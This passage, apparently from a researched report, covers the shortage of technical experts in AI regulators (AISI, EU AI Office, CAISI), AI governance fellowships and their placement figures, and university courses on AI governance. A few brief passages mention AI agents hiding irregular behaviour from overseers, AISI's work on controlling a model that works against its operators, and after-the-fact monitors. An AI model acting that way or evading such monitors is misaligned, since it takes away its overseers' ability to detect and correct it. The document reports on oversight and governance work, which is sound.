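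A current model can probably go through SB 53's definition clause by clause in minutes and suggest several ways to redraft it. That saves a lawyer time, but someone still has to choose how many unnecessary reports to accept to catch one important incident. The analysis also depends on facts that the company holds. METR and Redwood could examine the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

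## Technical experts and recruitment by governments

METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them, but a regulator can insist on more. From August 2026, AI companies must answer the EU AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This access is little use unless someone at the office can read an AI agent's logs and tell whether the agent hid something.

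### Rules that assume tools nobody has

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined how far AI rules depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They read the EU's AI Act, the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and two Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes and other synthetic media. They picked out requirements about data, computing power, models and outputs, and compared them with the best available research.

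The AI Act's rule on computing power is hard to enforce. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose systemic risks, so its developer must notify the Commission. In 2024 nobody had a method for checking whether a company was training such a model, though researchers had suggested chips that would report or limit their own calculations.

The act also requires developers of high-risk systems to address bias in their data, and to do so they need a definition of fairness. A hiring program could select the same share of men and women, or make mistakes about each at the same rate, but often it can't do both. The European and American documents called for tests of powerful models, though for many risks no test existed, and it was unclear how reliable the existing tests were. Watermarks for AI-generated content had improved a lot, but AI-generated content without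 a watermark was still difficult to detect.

Reuel and colleagues chose examples and didn't count how many requirements were enforceable, so their comparison can't show how common such gaps are. The American part is also out of date. The Blueprint never had legal force, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts on returning to office (Fortune, 2025).

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, he recalls that when the institute began studying how to contain a model that works against its operators, no AI company had such safeguards, so his colleagues had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors that review their models' actions, but only after the event, so they may not stop an attack in progress.

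In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even when they only book a flight. Checking that the booking is correct would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda whose contributors include Anderljung and Garfinkel of GovAI, lists many such problems.

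### Why regulators want their own experts

Even if a regulator waits for universities or companies to develop missing tests, Reuel and colleagues argue that it needs technical staff to decide which risks deserve attention, turn a law's aims into checkable requirements, and catch companies that break them. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the American aviation regulator didn't fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes. The software was classified as low-risk and escaped closer checks, although limited resources and industry pressure also contributed to the failure.

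Regulators can pass some of this work to private auditors, who can offer higher salaries, or to standards bodies. But Reuel and colleagues found few organisations able to audit AI models, and standards bodies get most of their expertise from the industry whose obligations they are defining.

Reuel and colleagues' evidence that governments are short of experts is weaker. They cite American data showing that less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates went into government, while over 65% went to companies. The source dates from 2017, and the low share could reflect a lack of government jobs as easily as a lack of interest in them. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well prepared governments are.

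80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a current career guide, is more definite that people with quantitative backgrounds are badly undersupplied in policy work, with far more jobs open than people qualified to fill them. One of its examples is the October 2022 US export restriction, which banned sales of chips above a certain performance. Within months, Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers with the same basic design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. Someone who understood chips might have predicted this.

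80,000 Hours relies on conversations with experts and doesn't count vacancies. It thinks a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough for policy jobs in Washington, if the person can explain technical ideas to a senator's aide. If so, many thousands of people could do the work, and the shortage should shrink as more of them hear about these jobs, unless pay or hiring rules keep them out.

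### Three public employers

The best-known public bodies that test or regulate advanced AI are AISI, the EU AI Office and the American CAISI.

| | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (EU) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | About 28 technical posts affordable on $10 million a year (estimate) |
| Vacancies | No technical posts listed in late November 2026 | About 40 contract posts planned for 2027 | Research scientist advertised in December 2025 |
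| Pay | £125,000 to £145,000 for senior researchers in 2025 | Not given in the call for applicants | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| Citizenship for technical posts | Almost any | EU | US |

AISI has the most money, and in October the British government promised it an extra £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles, possibly because the institute had filled its posts or was between hiring rounds. Irving, however, was inviting experienced research directors to do his job, which fits the pattern of senior people being the hardest to find.

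The AI Office has reached the size the Commission planned when it set the office up in 2024. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 further openings for 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. These openings depend on a budget that politicians had not yet agreed. The technology specialists could include social scientists who design surveys and experiments, and the lawyers need experience of EU digital, competition or product-safety law. The openings therefore call for two of the three methods described in the previous section.

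The table's figure for CAISI is based on an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that price, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power. A loan from a federal technology fund raises its budget this year to about $15 million, enough for 42 people. IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

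Turnover is most visible among leaders. AISI has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Irving was leaving for family reasons. CAISI's leadership has been much less stable this year. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but dropped him within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the reversal to his ties to Anthropic. In Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

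His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The department told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November CAISI still had only an acting head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

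All three bodies are new, prominent and close to frontier AI, so they probably attract experts more easily than an ordinary ministry does. Even in Britain, another government AI unit had filled only 43 of its 70 posts ten months after its launch (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). The three cases can show that a barrier exists, and sometimes that a government can remove it, but they differ in budget, law and politics at once, so they can't show how common a barrier is elsewhere or which one matters most.

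### What higher pay can fix

AISI pays technical staff an allowance on top of the government salary scale, so it can compete for engineers without raising everyone's pay. A 2025 advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered a base salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of up to £76,230, for a total of up to £145,000. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, just under £20,000 a year in this case. Other British departments may follow to some extent, since the government announced in May 2026 that it would make it easier for managers to request higher pay for specialist roles.

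CAISI's December 2025 job advertisement offered at most $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need higher salaries, which the government can offer through special hiring categories. To pay more without hiring fewer people, CAISI would need a larger budget as well as permission. If it paid $300,000 and overheads rose in proportion, $10 million would cover 18 posts instead of 28.

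NIST, CAISI's parent agency, advertised one of its posts under a "direct-hire authority" for occupations in which it has a "severe shortage of candidates". This official statement of scarcity covers whole occupations and concerns candidates at government pay, so it doesn't show how many people would apply for twice the salary.

Governments don't need to match AI companies' pay completely, because they offer things that companies can't. AISI promises early access to several companies' models and direct influence on government policy. Irving valued the contact with senior decision-makers and found more room for independent research than he had expected at DeepMind. He was trying to recruit his successor, which gave him a reason to praise the job, but he had also taken it himself. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House hearing that he wants talented people to come to CAISI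 for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. A short stay makes low pay easier to accept, but the agency then loses people soon after they have learned how it works.

### What it can't fix

Citizenship rules exclude some candidates at any salary. CAISI's research scientist had to be an American citizen, and the AI Office requires EU citizenship and knowledge of two official EU languages. AISI can sponsor visas for people of almost any nationality, but only for technical posts. A Brazilian policy analyst, for example, would first need settled status in Britain or some other qualifying link.

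Security clearance can exclude foreign applicants even when the nationality rules would admit them. Britain's SC clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. The senior post in the 2025 advertisement required SC and willingness to undergo the higher check. An engineer in California could qualify for a visa and still have to live in Britain for two years before being eligible for that job. Not every AISI post requires clearance, but those dealing with national security are more likely to.

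The need to move is another obstacle, since the AI Office's jobs are in Brussels and CAISI's research post was in Washington or San Francisco. AISI also offers desks in six other British cities, but allows only occasional remote work from abroad.

The AI Office's hiring procedure is long. Candidates for jobs in 2027 had to fill in a form by 8 September 2026 and also register in a separate EU database. When a post opens, the office searches its records for the best matches, who may then have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Lawyers need a degree that a member state recognises and two or three years of relevant practice. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, after which the recruit must find another kind of post or leave. AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, followed by one or two skills assessments and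 two to four interviews.

Political change worries people who already have secure jobs. In February 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Across the government, such cuts fell on probationary employees, who can make up a large share of the experts in a young agency. The political philosopher Rob Reich, who had recently left CAISI's predecessor, said in March that the cuts had not yet reached it, as far as he knew. In October Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported more layoffs at NIST and other Commerce agencies, which a judge temporarily blocked. Higher pay might compensate someone for this risk, but it can't restore a director's authority or bring back a team that has already left.

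### Experts on someone else's payroll

Governments can also borrow experts. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), Reich recalls being roughly the fifth person to join the American AI Safety Institute, in April 2024. Stanford lent him to the government and kept paying him, and he thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. American law allows universities and foundations to do this, which Reich found rather strange. He left after about nine months, partly because his sabbatical was running out and partly because nobody knew what the new administration would do with the institute.

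The TechCongress fellowship places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Reuel and colleagues recommend both fellowships as supported ways into policy work. Unlike research fellowships, they can place newcomers inside the institutions that make the rules, where fellows can learn how a bill or an agency works.

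Companies pay for placements too. In January 2026 the British government announced that AI fellows, funded with $1 million from Meta, would spend a year building tools for transport, public safety and national security, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. A bill in the US Congress would create a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists pay for similar programmes at NIST.

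One objection to privately funded experts is that their funders may influence the rules. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had links to leading AI companies and strong views about which risks mattered. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Horizon replied that its programme exists to supply expertise and does not promote particular policies.

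That reply deals with the idea that donors give fellows instructions, but a donor can also influence policy by choosing which experts to pay for. If most of the fellows in Congress worry about extreme risks, legislators will hear less about discrimination or jobs. But an office without its own expert may have to ask company lobbyists to explain the technology, and they have a more direct interest in the answer than donors do. Publishing the name of each fellow's funder and keeping fellows off decisions that affect the funder's investments would reduce the problem, though neither would change which experts the donor selects.

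Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, as Burns had, and may still own shares. One NIST post in AI evaluation requires a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year thereafter, which lets the agency find and manage a conflict without ruling the person out in advance. In Britain, the chair of a public research agency took a senior job at Anthropic and intended to keep both roles. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions.

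## Fellowships and short courses

Schemes that place technologists in Congress or a ministry suit people who already have expertise. Someone newer to AI governance who doesn't want another degree usually starts with a free online course. They then apply for a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term programme of supervised research or policy work, and hope it leads to a job.

The route is often less orderly than this. Clay (2025), in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, recalls finishing a selective programme for people not yet at university, then spending six months applying to fellowships without success. A reader replied that people typically take an introductory course, apply to the paid fellowships in case they get in, do an unpaid project, and then apply to the paid ones again. Another reader thought one of the main unpaid programmes was no longer easy to get into either.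 Experience in another field may not help much. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and consulting called their move into the field the most complicated career change they had made.

### BlueDot Impact's governance course

BlueDot Impact is a London nonprofit that has taught free online courses on AI and biosecurity since 2022. According to its *Technical AI Safety*, it has trained more than 10,000 people.

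BlueDot Impact's governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units consists of four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour online discussion in a small group led by someone who works in AI governance. As recently as July 2026, BlueDot Impact listed the course at 25 hours, with about eight people in a group, and recommended taking its AI strategy course first.

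The syllabus covers the policies, international coordination and institutional decisions that affect the most capable AI systems. Most examples come from the United States, with others from Britain, the EU and China, and participants discuss why a policy that works in one country might fail in another. Earlier versions spent more time on the dangers. In the reading list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, the third week is about the difficulty of making AI safe, and standards and regulation appear only in the fourth. By April 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* covered risks, standards and regulation, and foreign policy.

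A course like this can fill some of the gaps that employers notice in junior candidates, such as not knowing how governments make policy. But 40 hours is too short to learn to design a survey or draft a statute, and BlueDot Impact tells applicants that the course includes no research placement. The course also leaves out corporate compliance, so it prepares people poorly for many of the jobs that banks and other ordinary companies advertise.

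Other courses are for people who already have a policy job. GovAI runs a free 12-week programme for staff in the US government and think tanks, with three hours of reading and a two-hour evening session each week.

### A fellowship at GovAI

GovAI's main fellowship lasts three months. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes how GovAI chose fellows for last summer. Applicants sent in a written application, and those who passed took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. The best did a paid work test in January and had an interview in February. GovAI promised decisions in March for a start on 8 June. The deadline for summer 2027 was 22 November, more than six months before the start, so the fellowship is little help to someone who needs work soon.

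GovAI looks for clear and even-handed research, useful knowledge, openness to criticism, and good judgement about which questions are important and answerable. It doesn't require a degree, but it expects the most promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or professional work in policy or a related area.

Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal and work on it for about ten weeks. They meet their supervisor weekly, present unfinished work to other fellows, and attend seminars and question sessions with experts. They may produce a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post. GovAI pays £12,000 plus support for travel to London, and can sponsor a temporary visa. MATS, whose fellowship is mostly technical, offers $5,000 a month, housing and meals, according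 to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

In 2025 GovAI ran two groups of fellows in London and its first in Washington. Their number more than doubled that year, and GovAI planned for about 100 in 2026. Some of the 2025 fellows have gone to the British AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. A first post may be temporary. GovAI's Research Scholars, of whom there were 15 in 2025, hold one-year visiting positions and can spend part of the year on loan to a government department. GovAI gave three former scholars longer-term research jobs.

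### Low acceptance rates and empty places

The fieldbuilder who reviewed the public evidence on hiring in April 2026 found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work on extreme risks. They include the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027, a 10-week programme with separate tracks for governance and technical governance, and IAPS's AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027, which begins with two weeks in Washington.

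The fieldbuilder guessed that these fellowships produce several hundred fellows a year. If the true number is 500, it equals the whole non-technical workforce McAleese counted in 2025. That workforce was growing by about 30% a year, or 150 people, so most fellows would have to replace someone leaving or find an employer McAleese didn't count, such as a ministry or an ordinary company. Some people also finish two fellowships and appear twice in the total.

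These programmes reject nearly everyone who applies. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* puts that fellowship's acceptance rate at around 3% and the rates of similar fellowships between 1% and 5%. GovAI's rate is below 1%. Yet the fieldbuilder found that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for.

This is partly because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose ten fellowships have 50 places each, and 2,500 people each apply to five of them. Each fellowship gets 1,250 applications on average and can accept only 4% of them, but there are enough places for 20% of the people. If only 300 of the 2,500 meet the fellowships' standard, 200 places stay empty, even though more than 97% of applications are unsuccessful.

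ML4Good, which runs short training programmes in AI safety, described such a standard in a reply to Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. If 15 of 100 applicants pass, it runs the programme for 15 people, even if it has room for 25. Empty places therefore suggest that organisers can't find enough people they consider good enough, but some rejected applicants may be suitable because selection tests are unreliable. The fieldbuilder thought fellowships were probably losing many promising people this way, and suggested that they refer strong rejected candidates to each other. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other ways of learning.

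### What the placement figures count

Programmes usually judge themselves by how many alumni later work in the field. The best-known figure is about 80%, from Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which compiled 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships. Of these, 218 were from MATS and 118 from GovAI. Clay observed that the figure was in line with MATS's own. These and other published figures measure different things:

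| Source | Share | Who is in the count | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | About 80% | People who list one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn | Working in AI safety, including governance |
| MATS | 80% | Alumni from before 2025, mostly technical | Went on to work on AI safety |
| GovAI | About 60% | Alumni a year after the fellowship | A longer-term job in AI governance |
| BlueDot Impact | 36% | All 342 people offered a place on a 2022 technical course | Working roughly full time on AI safety in 2024 |

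GovAI's 60% may look worse than the other figures mainly because GovAI defines success more narrowly. It excludes people in technical AI safety and people in temporary posts, and both groups could count as successes under Clay's definition.

Clay calls the 80% figure preliminary. It relied on AI tools to extract the data and on a quick, subjective judgement about who worked in AI safety. Clay also estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on their profile. If half of the missing alumni stayed in the field, the true share would be 60% to 65%. Clay later agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS does.

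About 11% of the people profiled had gone on to another fellowship, and at ERA, the Cambridge programme, the share was 20%. A second fellowship can be useful, as a second internship can, but it also means that some alumni hadn't yet found a lasting job.

### Placement and counterfactual effect

Even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made to what its participants went on to do. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 of them work in AI governance a year later. They were keen and able enough to win a place, so perhaps 60 would have found such work anyway. In that case, the fellowship brought 20 people into the field.

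The effect on the field as a whole may be smaller still. If employers had an equally good candidate for 12 of those 20 jobs, the field has gained eight people, a tenth of the headline figure.

How many people the field gains depends on which jobs are hard to fill. If the fellowship trains people in policy development and employers can't find anyone else who can do it, the field may gain all 20. If it trains junior researchers and each vacancy already attracts dozens of good ones, the field could gain almost no one. A funder who wants to relieve a shortage needs to know where alumni work and who else applied for those jobs.

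Fellowships can also help people who would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. If the fellowship in the example got each of the 60 a job six months earlier, the field would gain 30 years of work, as long as the jobs would otherwise have been empty. Employers may also save time, because candidates have already been tested during the fellowship.

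BlueDot Impact has come closest to separating the two measures for a short course. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people who were offered a place on a course about making AI systems do what people intend. When they were accepted, 18 of them worked on AI safety. Two years later 123 did, an increase of 105. But 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

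By this count, the course changed the careers of at most 6% of those offered a place. That may still be good value, since at roughly £440 per student the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20, which is less than GovAI pays one fellow. The count could be too low, since some of the 85 might have given up without the course. It could also be too high, because ChatGPT came out later that year and drew many people to the subject. BlueDot was also evaluating its own course, which covered technical safety, not governance.

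### Comparing fellows with rejected applicants

BlueDot turned down 108 applicants for that course and could have looked up their careers for a rough comparison. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, checked 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the Horizon fellowship but not GovAI. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and those that mentioned counterfactual effects had only asked participants about them. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

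Participants may not know what they would have done without the program. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. But people willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor, which MATS provides.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. Because selection is imprecise, the two groups should be similar in ability, and a researcher could look up most of their careers on LinkedIn. With enough applicants, the researcher could plot later success against application scores and look for a jump at the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Using old application scores this way would require applicants' consent or another legal basis.

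A single programme is usually too small for a reliable comparison between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed out. Suppose 80% of fellows and 65% of near-misses work in the field 18 months later. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 600 in each group, pooled from several programmes, the margin falls to 5 points. Also, people who narrowly miss one fellowship often get into another, so the comparison would measure the value of the first fellowship in particular and understate the value of fellowships in general.

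ML4Good objected that the comparison would provide no information about the top three participants, for whom it mainly runs the programme and who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable. The comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

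GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve its outreach, selection and career support. Adding the applicants who nearly got in would also let GovAI estimate its effect on alumni's careers.

### Training for people who don't want to do research

In August 2025 Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, including governance. Only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism considered leadership, policy expertise and media work the skills most worth recruiting for.

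Clay argued that this imbalance discourages good operators, managers and advocates in several ways. Research fellowships filter them out at the start, although someone who narrowly misses a research place might be outstanding at government work. Newcomers see research as the approved route and don't try anything else. A researcher can show commitment to the field by doing a fellowship, but an experienced manager from a technology company has no similar way to show it.

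One reader with long experience of hiring disagreed with the last point and, if forced to choose, would pick the researcher, because a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager may never understand the technology well enough to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out. This argument is convincing for the head of a technical team, but less so for a fundraiser, lobbyist or head of operations, who needs to understand the policy issues and little of the mathematics.

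Other replies suggested reasons for the imbalance. One was that there is already a lot of training for government work, whereas nobody knows how to train leaders well. Another was that employers hesitate to give operations work to beginners, because a badly run event or payroll harms the whole organisation, while weak research mostly wastes a mentor's time.

Several programmes have since changed. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was for people with experience in areas such as communications, advocacy, events and fundraising, and paid them the same as researchers. The advertisement invited applicants to propose their own projects, but GovAI or partner organisations now suggest them, according to the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Partners in summer 2026 included the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. This partly answers the worry about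 beginners, because the employer chooses a task it is willing to hand over. MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and ML4Good started a governance version of its training. The first applied fellows finished only in August, so it is too early to know whether they will find the jobs that employers struggle to fill.

### Why money alone can't expand fellowships

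A fellowship can buy more desks and pay more stipends fairly quickly, but finding supervisors is harder. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each group. The mentors are volunteers and choose their own fellows. Kidd wrote that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the most talented applicants. MATS can't easily add places without more strong mentors.

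If supervising one GovAI fellow takes four hours a week, including reading drafts, 100 fellows need 4,800 hours a year, or the time of nearly three full-time staff. A donor could easily pay three salaries, but the hours have to come from people who know the subject well and would otherwise be doing their own research or advising officials. GovAI had only 17 people on its research team at the end of 2025, which helps explain why it also uses outside supervisors.

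Programmes can spread supervisors' time further by giving some of their work to others. In Washington, GovAI assigns one research manager to coach about ten fellows and keep their projects on course, so the supervisor only has to advise on the subject. Research managers are scarce too, although a good one doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher. AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, has lower requirements for project leaders. This lets it run many more projects, but some of the leaders are still learning themselves.

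Short courses have found teachers more easily than fellowships have. In 2022 BlueDot Impact struggled to recruit enough people to lead discussions, and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. It now employs trained teachers who work at least half time and lead five to ten groups each. Hiring solved the problem because BlueDot can train people to lead discussions of set readings. Supervising original research, for example on how to audit an AI company, takes years of experience. Few people have that experience, and AI companies are hiring many of them. Some keep teaching after joining these companies, and MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

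## How universities are building AI governance courses

Many fellowships rely on volunteer experts to supervise newcomers. Universities already pay people to teach, and a lecturer can teach 30 students almost as easily as 10. But someone on staff has to know AI governance well enough to teach it, and a department has to agree to offer the course.

Most of the evidence about these courses comes from syllabuses and course catalogues, which show what teachers planned to cover and how they planned to assess students, but not whether students learned the material.

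### What reviews of syllabuses have found

The usual baseline is *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020), a study of 115 university courses on technology ethics. The most common subjects included law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which also summarises later research. The sample included only ethics courses, so the study can't show how many students take one. In a companion paper, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) looked separately at AI ethics courses and at technical AI courses that include some ethics. Later studies suggest that most students who encounter the subject do so in a technical course.

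For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) collected 3,395 computing syllabuses from the country's top-ranked engineering institutions. Only 75 courses (2.2%) mentioned AI ethics or a closely related subject, such as algorithmic fairness or the social effects of AI. Of those 75, 60% covered it in a single session, and about five were entirely about AI ethics. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions had detailed curricula on their websites, so the sample probably favours teachers who like to share their materials.

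*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) found AI ethics in 83 of 955 syllabuses (8.7%) from top American universities, again mostly for one or two sessions. That share is much higher than the Indian one, but the two are not directly comparable because the American sample included only AI-related courses, while the Indian sample covered computing in general. If a quarter of the Indian courses were about AI, and all 75 with ethics content were among them, the Indian share would also be about 9%.

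A degree can require students to take an ethics course even if few courses cover ethics. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* cites one study in which 33% of 250 computing programmes required a separate ethics course, and another in which 55% of bachelor's programmes required some ethics teaching, either in its own course or within a technical one. Such requirements are only slightly more common in AI degrees. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched 569 institutions that produce 86% of American computer science graduates. Of the 66 AI majors whose requirements they could analyse, 38% required a course in AI ethics, as did 24% of 87 AI minors.

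Ethics teaching overlaps with governance teaching but doesn't replace it. In the Indian sample of 75 courses, 42% dealt with privacy, law and data governance and 32% with accountability and policy, compared with 18% for bias and fairness. But a student can't learn to interpret the EU's AI Act in one session, and none of the syllabuses described an assessment of the ethics material. *The AI Policy Module* (2025), which describes teaching material for computer science students, notes that when their degrees require ethics, the course generally covers computing as a whole.

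*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to help assess 24 syllabuses from 16 institutions. The researchers found some of the syllabuses through a conference on access and equity, and 18 were for graduate courses. The instructors are probably more committed to the subject than most, so their courses can illustrate good practice but not what a typical student is taught.

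Future officials are more likely to study public policy or administration than computing. Teaching Public Service's *We reviewed 200 public policy masters degrees. Only one teaches AI governance* covers the top 100 programmes in the United States and the top 100 in Europe. Only Linköping University in Sweden had a core course that explicitly covered AI governance and ethics. Another 13 American and 14 European programmes offered an elective. The review reports that less than 30% had a core course on any kind of digital technology, but its own figures put the share well below that, at 29 of 200 programmes, or 14.5%.

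Teaching Public Service promotes its own digital government syllabus, which more than 80 universities use, so it has a reason to look for gaps. Its count would also miss a required public law course that spent a week on automated decisions without advertising it. But even if 20 programmes had such a week, only about one in ten programmes overall would require students to study the subject.

### Six courses

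Most of the new teaching is in electives, which individual teachers can start without changing a degree's requirements. The most detailed syllabus comes from Stanford, where Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) taught *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in autumn 2025. The course had 20 lectures of 90 minutes each and no prerequisites. Its teachers included Nate Persily, a law professor; Rob Reich, a political philosopher; and Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, both computer scientists. Reich had recently worked at the American AI Safety Institute, and Reuel had been a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

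The course begins with rival predictions about AI and the history of governing nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet. Students then learn how AI models work and how to measure bias. They study European and American law in the fourth week and turn to China, India, Southeast Asia and Africa in the fifth. Later lectures cover chips, national security, company safety policies, tests of AI models, copyright and AI agents. The reading is heavy, with 218 pages listed for the lecture on bias alone, including a proof that some definitions of fairness conflict and a long article on race and criminal justice.

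Students outside the law school do three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade, and attendance counts for the other 10%. They first write a philosophy paper of at least 3,000 words, and then work in groups of up to three on a policy memo for a specific reader. For the last assignment, they choose something a model might be able to do, such as deceive or persuade people, criticise the existing tests for it, and design a better one that regulators could use. This is good practice in turning a vague worry into a question precise enough for an engineer to answer, an ability that employers described as rare.

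Students may use AI for all of this if they disclose how, but they fail the course if their work contains any invented fact or citation.

Harvard Kennedy School teaches AI governance in DPI-685, an introductory course for students of law, computing, social science or policy. Its topics include the technical basics, regulation around the world, labour markets, the geopolitics of computing power, and risks ranging from privacy to AI that does its own research. By the end, students should be able to read primary documents such as laws critically and make workable proposals.

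Law schools tend to start from legal practice. At the University of Florida, Nguyen's *AI Foundations & Legal Practice* (2025) first teaches law students what AI can and can't do, then how different levels of government regulate it. The class meets twice a week for 55 minutes. Harvard Law School expects more of applicants to its *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), giving preference to students who have taken a technology course and ideally know something about AI.

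Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University in Indiana, worked on the study of four million job advertisements described earlier. His graduate course, *Technology, AI, and Ethics in Policy and Public Administration* (Schiff, 2025), introduces students to how public bodies adopt AI. Students apply policy analysis to cases such as buying AI systems for an agency and setting standards, according to Purdue University. A second course, *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026), covers how companies and other organisations manage the AI they use, which is closer to what commercial employers advertise for. Students take it online in their own time, which suits people with jobs.

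*AI for Government and Nonprofits* (2026), a sample syllabus from Rutgers University's school of public affairs (SPAA), includes a practical session with AI tools. For the final project, students evaluate or design a way for a particular public body or charity to govern its use of AI.

The University of Oxford's computer science department teaches an *AI Governance* module as part of a master's programme for professionals. The module covers how and why AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures, followed by fundamental rights and regulation.

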